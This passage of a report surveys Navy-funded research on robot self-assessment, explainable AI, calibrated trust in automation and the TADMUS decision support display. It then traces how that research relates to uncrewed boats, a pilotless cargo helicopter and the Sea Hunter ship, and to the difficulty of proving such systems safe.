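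ONR also funded methods for robots to estimate how well they will perform a task. In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, Frasca and Scheutz (2022) had a robot record how often each of its actions succeeded and how long it took. In the simplest case, the chance of completing a sequence is the product of the chances for its steps, so a robot that succeeds at each fetch 95 percent of the time would complete six in a row about 74 percent of the time. But some failures only show up in later steps, as when a robot drops a tray, drives to the next table, and fails when it tries to put the tray down. The robot therefore simulates the whole task many times to make its estimate.

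Frasca and Scheutz compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones. For fetching a large gear, the robot correctly predicted its success rate and the step most likely to fail. Its predictions were less accurate for a longer task, collecting six parts in a tray and delivering the tray. In a real run, the software could not find a way for the arm to pick up the full tray, which had not happened in the simulations.

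*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), also funded by ONR, addresses part of this weakness. Designers list the assumptions built into the robot's software and write checks that test them as the robot works. For the mine detector, one such assumption would be that the water is clear. The robot then uses its past experience to estimate how much any broken assumption will reduce its performance. The method predicted performance accurately in two simulated navigation tasks and with a real robot that arranged blocks. However, it depends on designers thinking of the right assumptions, and it takes effort that could have gone into improving the robot's performance.

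### Tests of whether explanations help

The time it takes to read explanations may most disadvantage the people who need them least. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, with funding from the Air Force, NASA and others. Thirty people built a house in the video game Minecraft with a software partner that gathered and crafted materials. Each person worked under three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase about what the partner was doing, and a decision tree that showed the rules behind its choices.

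The researchers separated 17 experts from 13 novices by how long each person took to build the house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not help them. Experts were slower with explanations. Yet both groups rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing.

The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the build times. The partner was cooperative by design, so experts may have been able to predict it without help. An explanation could help an expert more if the partner sometimes made serious mistakes.

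Transparency might also cause over-reliance, though this is a prediction. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) built a computer model of how people decide to rely on an automated search assistant, and it matched human data well. According to Bhattacharyya and Carroll, Lebiere and colleagues predict that someone could manipulate transparency cues to make people rely on automation too much or too little. An experiment by Hussein and colleagues, described in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, had more encouraging results. Trust based on a simulated drone swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, whereas trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections.

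Machines that report their own ability have helped users in small tests. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online navigation study in which a robot's self-assessment helped operators see when to rely on the robot and improved their performance.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), which does not name ONR as a sponsor, compared two image classifiers that were each right 80 percent of the time. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other had a separate network trained to predict its mistakes. Each signaled for help when its confidence was low, and a person could choose whether to step in.

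In the first round, eight people each labeled 50 images with each classifier. With the classifier that had the better self-assessment, unnecessary takeovers fell from 9.4 to 4.1 per session and missed errors from 4.8 to 2.4. Team accuracy rose from 90 to 95 percent. Trust rose by about 34 percent, although the classifiers were equally accurate. A second round with eight more people gave similar results.

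This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about confidence displays, since a confidence figure that does not track mistakes is of little use. Language models can now express such estimates in fluent English, but this does not make the estimates more accurate. All 16 participants worked at the company that ran the test and had experience with AI, and they could review every answer, which the operator of a distant vehicle cannot do. Warmsley and colleagues also acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in unfamiliar situations, when an operator would need it most.

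## Use of the research in naval systems

ONR sponsored a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), on a problem that two incidents had exposed. In May 1987 the commander of the frigate USS Stark, in the Persian Gulf, judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless and did not engage it, and its missiles killed sailors on board. In July 1988 the commander of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an approaching Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing everyone aboard. Changing how readily crews fired would make one of these mistakes less likely but the other more likely, so crews needed a better way to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

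The Vincennes crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, according to Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*. Five people at separate displays in the combat information center, the room from which officers fight the ship, reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. The consoles showed only the current altitude, as a number, so to notice a change an officer had to remember the last figure and subtract, often while checking several other aircraft.

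### Errors at the existing consoles

Researchers first measured how crews performed with existing equipment. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes ten teams that worked through simulated air-defense problems on desktop computers set up like the consoles of an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes. Expert observers counted 148 errors. In 33 of them, a team lost track of the overall situation, and in another 21, nobody acted on something a team member had said. In one scenario, a team repeatedly confused the track number of a neutral aircraft with that of a declared hostile, even when giving orders.

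Some behavior was hard to score. If a ship turns, its crew can see whether an aircraft changes course to follow, but only one of the ten teams tried this. Hutchins and Kowalski thought the maneuver would have been very effective, but did not think it fair to mark a team down for leaving it out.

The data were also ambiguous. A crew may have about a dozen facts about an aircraft, but two or three of them are rarely enough to identify it. Hutchins and colleagues explain that an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet may well be, but many threatening and harmless aircraft fly between those altitudes. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude could be aiming a weapon, or its pilot could have an innocent reason.

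Another study in the program looked at how officers on Aegis cruisers made 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. In about 87 percent of their judgments about the situation, they matched what they saw to a familiar pattern. In the rest, they built a story to explain facts that did not seem to fit together. When they chose what to do, they compared several options only 5 percent of the time. A decision aid that scored every option, as traditional decision theory recommended, would have required officers to work in a way they rarely did.

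### What the new display showed

The researchers built a decision support system, software that organizes information for the person making a decision. It served the captain and the tactical action officer, who together decide how the ship responds to a threat. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, an ONR-funded paper, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which tell the user what to do, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They mostly chose status displays. An officer who sees only an instruction to engage has to work backward to find out whether it is justified. Officers who tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire.

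| Part of the display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, altitude, course and range, and the system's own assessment of the threat |
| Track history | The aircraft's past path, with the reach of its weapons and of the ship's |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest point for each planned action, and which actions the crew had taken |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a reading of the aircraft's intent, and the assumptions behind it |
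| Comparison to normal values | Whether each fact fitted a typical threat or non-threat |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts and the next action for each |

The track history dealt directly with the Vincennes crew's mistake by letting an officer see at a glance that an aircraft was climbing. The basis for assessment was meant for harder cases. Its design came from research on jurors, who tend to arrange evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it.

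Suppose an aircraft at 12,000 feet is descending toward the ship and does not answer radio warnings. Its descent, heading and silence all support the view that it is a threat. The lack of any hostile radar signal counts against that view, and the officer has to assume that the aircraft carries a weapon. If the officer instead concludes that the aircraft is harmless, the descent is hard to explain, and the officer has to assume that the pilot cannot hear the warnings. Seeing these assumptions written down also helps the officer decide what to check next. For example, a friendly aircraft nearby could look for a weapon.

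The designers hoped this layout would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports an early judgment. In the earlier tests, some officers had kept their first impression of an aircraft throughout a scenario, whatever new information came in.

### The test with eight crews

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the decision support system with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team ran two scenarios with the existing consoles alone and two with the new display added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, where many aircraft of uncertain intent appeared in a short time.

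The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

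Teams with the display issued about as many warnings as before and aimed fire-control radar at about as many aircraft. Several experts argued that these acts can provoke a pilot, so a commander who understands the situation well might reasonably hold off. But the researchers had predicted that teams with the display would delay these acts, and an unchanged number is weak evidence for that.

The evidence from the teams' conversations is more convincing. Team members exchanged less of the basic sensor data by voice, and they needed fewer clarifications about an aircraft's speed, altitude or electronic signals, all of which the display showed. They asked just as often where a contact was on the map, information the display did not yet show. Enthusiasm for a new tool would not easily explain why questions became less frequent only when the display provided the answer.

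The test could not separate the effects of the display's different parts. Officers mostly used the upper half, which they could read quickly. The basis for assessment was in the lower half, but they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. That rating is the main evidence that the display would help prevent a repeat of the Vincennes shootdown, since Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft with and without the display.

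### From the laboratory toward the fleet

The researchers then added a map and removed the comparison to normal values, which officers had disliked. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested the revised display with 12 users. They completed 84 percent of their tasks, short of the 90 percent goal. Half could not correctly identify the potential threats, and a quarter misjudged whether an aircraft was close enough to release its weapons.

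All 12 users nevertheless said they enjoyed the system and that it would be a significant step forward, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they could use it. Some errors probably came from inexperience, since several users asked for training, but others had simpler causes, such as the buttons for changing the map's scale, which most users thought were the wrong way round.

Schmorrow expected a formal test aboard a ship in 1999. That year *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described the program's last experiment, held ashore at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers. Eight six-person teams would use the standard simulator, and another eight would also have the display and several hours of training in teamwork and decision making. Comparing the two groups could not show whether the display or the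 training caused any improvement, although five earlier teams had used the display without the training.

Neither account describes the display in service on a ship. Researchers also turned the program's training findings into a self-paced computer course, which is much easier to put on a ship than a new combat display.

The Navy laboratory in San Diego that had helped build the TADMUS display continued to work on shipboard consoles. Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, describes one of its projects, the Multimodal Watchstation, a concept for a console that would help smaller crews run air defense and attacks on land targets. At the time, the Navy wanted to cut the crew of a planned destroyer from 350 to 95. Osga traces important features of the console's decision aids to years of research on air defense, and the revised TADMUS display had used map symbols that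 Osga helped develop. But the watchstation project was meant to work out design requirements, and its engineers did not intend to field the console.

ONR also paid the San Diego laboratory to develop a display for controlling Tomahawk missiles, which Borja (2004) describes in *Integrating Usability Engineering in the Iterative Design Process*. One screen listed the missile tasks so that operators could supervise the software as it carried them out, and another showed a map. The laboratory tested successive versions through fiscal year 2003 with people from training centers, two destroyers and a fleet staff. The number of participants is 34 in the paper and 46 in the accompanying slides. The tests produced more than 300 recommendations, and the designers made changes in later versions.

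The display was a candidate for a later version of the Navy's Tomahawk control system, which brought it closer to use in the fleet than the Multimodal Watchstation. Some participants thought that one operator could do the work of a whole Tomahawk team, but Borja presents this as anecdotal feedback and reports no measured comparison with the existing system. The display's connection to TADMUS is a shared laboratory and a similar approach to design, rather than documented influence.

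### Boats, a helicopter and two ships

ONR's uncrewed vehicles are better known from demonstrations than from controlled tests with sailors. In August 2014, as many as 13 small boats escorted a larger ship on the James River in Virginia. Some boats drove themselves and others were under remote control. When an intruder appeared, boats left the escort to surround the intruder. One sailor could supervise the group, and ONR said that a person would make any decision to fire. In a 2016 demonstration in Chesapeake Bay, four boats divided a patrol area among themselves and could send one boat after an unknown vessel while the others kept patrolling.

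One sailor can supervise many boats because the sailor does not have to attend to each in turn, which the fan-out formula assumes an operator must do. ONR sponsored both the boats and the research on operators, but this does not show that one shaped the other. The boats' control software began as NASA software for Mars rovers.

The Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), a set of sensors and software that let a helicopter deliver supplies without a pilot, has a clearer link to that research. Cummings, who led many of the studies of operators and automated planners, was an early AACUS program officer. A Marine on the ground used a tablet to request supplies and give a destination. The software chose the route and landing site and steered around obstacles.

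In 2014 tests, a Marine who had never used the system learned to operate the tablet in 15 minutes. The short training time shows that requesting a delivery was easy, but it is much weaker evidence of calibrated trust, such as whether a Marine would know when to doubt the software's choice of landing site. The final demonstration took place at Quantico, Virginia, in December 2017 with a converted UH-1 helicopter, and ONR then passed the system to the Marine Corps for experiments.

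Sea Hunter started at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which transferred it to ONR in 2018. The ship steers itself and follows the rules for avoiding collisions, while people supervise remotely and only occasionally intervene. Sea Hunter and the similar Seahawk sailed to the western Pacific in 2023. Of these vehicles, the two ships are the closest to the fielded capability by which ONR intends to measure success under its 2026 strategy, because they have completed a long voyage rather than only short demonstrations. It is harder to say how much ONR's work on human–machine teaming contributed to them, since DARPA paid for the original design.

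### Accidents and the problem of proof

In August 2025 Reuters reported that two drone boats had collided during a Navy test off California. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit it and went over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person familiar with the accidents blamed a combination of software failures and human error. The captain of the towing boat clearly did not know what the drone was about to do, which is a failure of transparency whatever its cause in the software, though a better display might not have prevented either accident.

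The Navy also has no agreed method for showing that a vehicle and its supervisor are safe together. A vehicle can pass every test when tested alone and still send a warning that a busy supervisor misses. A supervisor who has learned one version of the software may misjudge how the next version will behave.

Testing the whole team is slow, and serious mistakes are rare. Suppose a crew completed 32 independent runs, as many as in the 1996 TADMUS test, without attacking a harmless aircraft. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as 9 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without such an attack, and a major change to the display could mean repeating them all.
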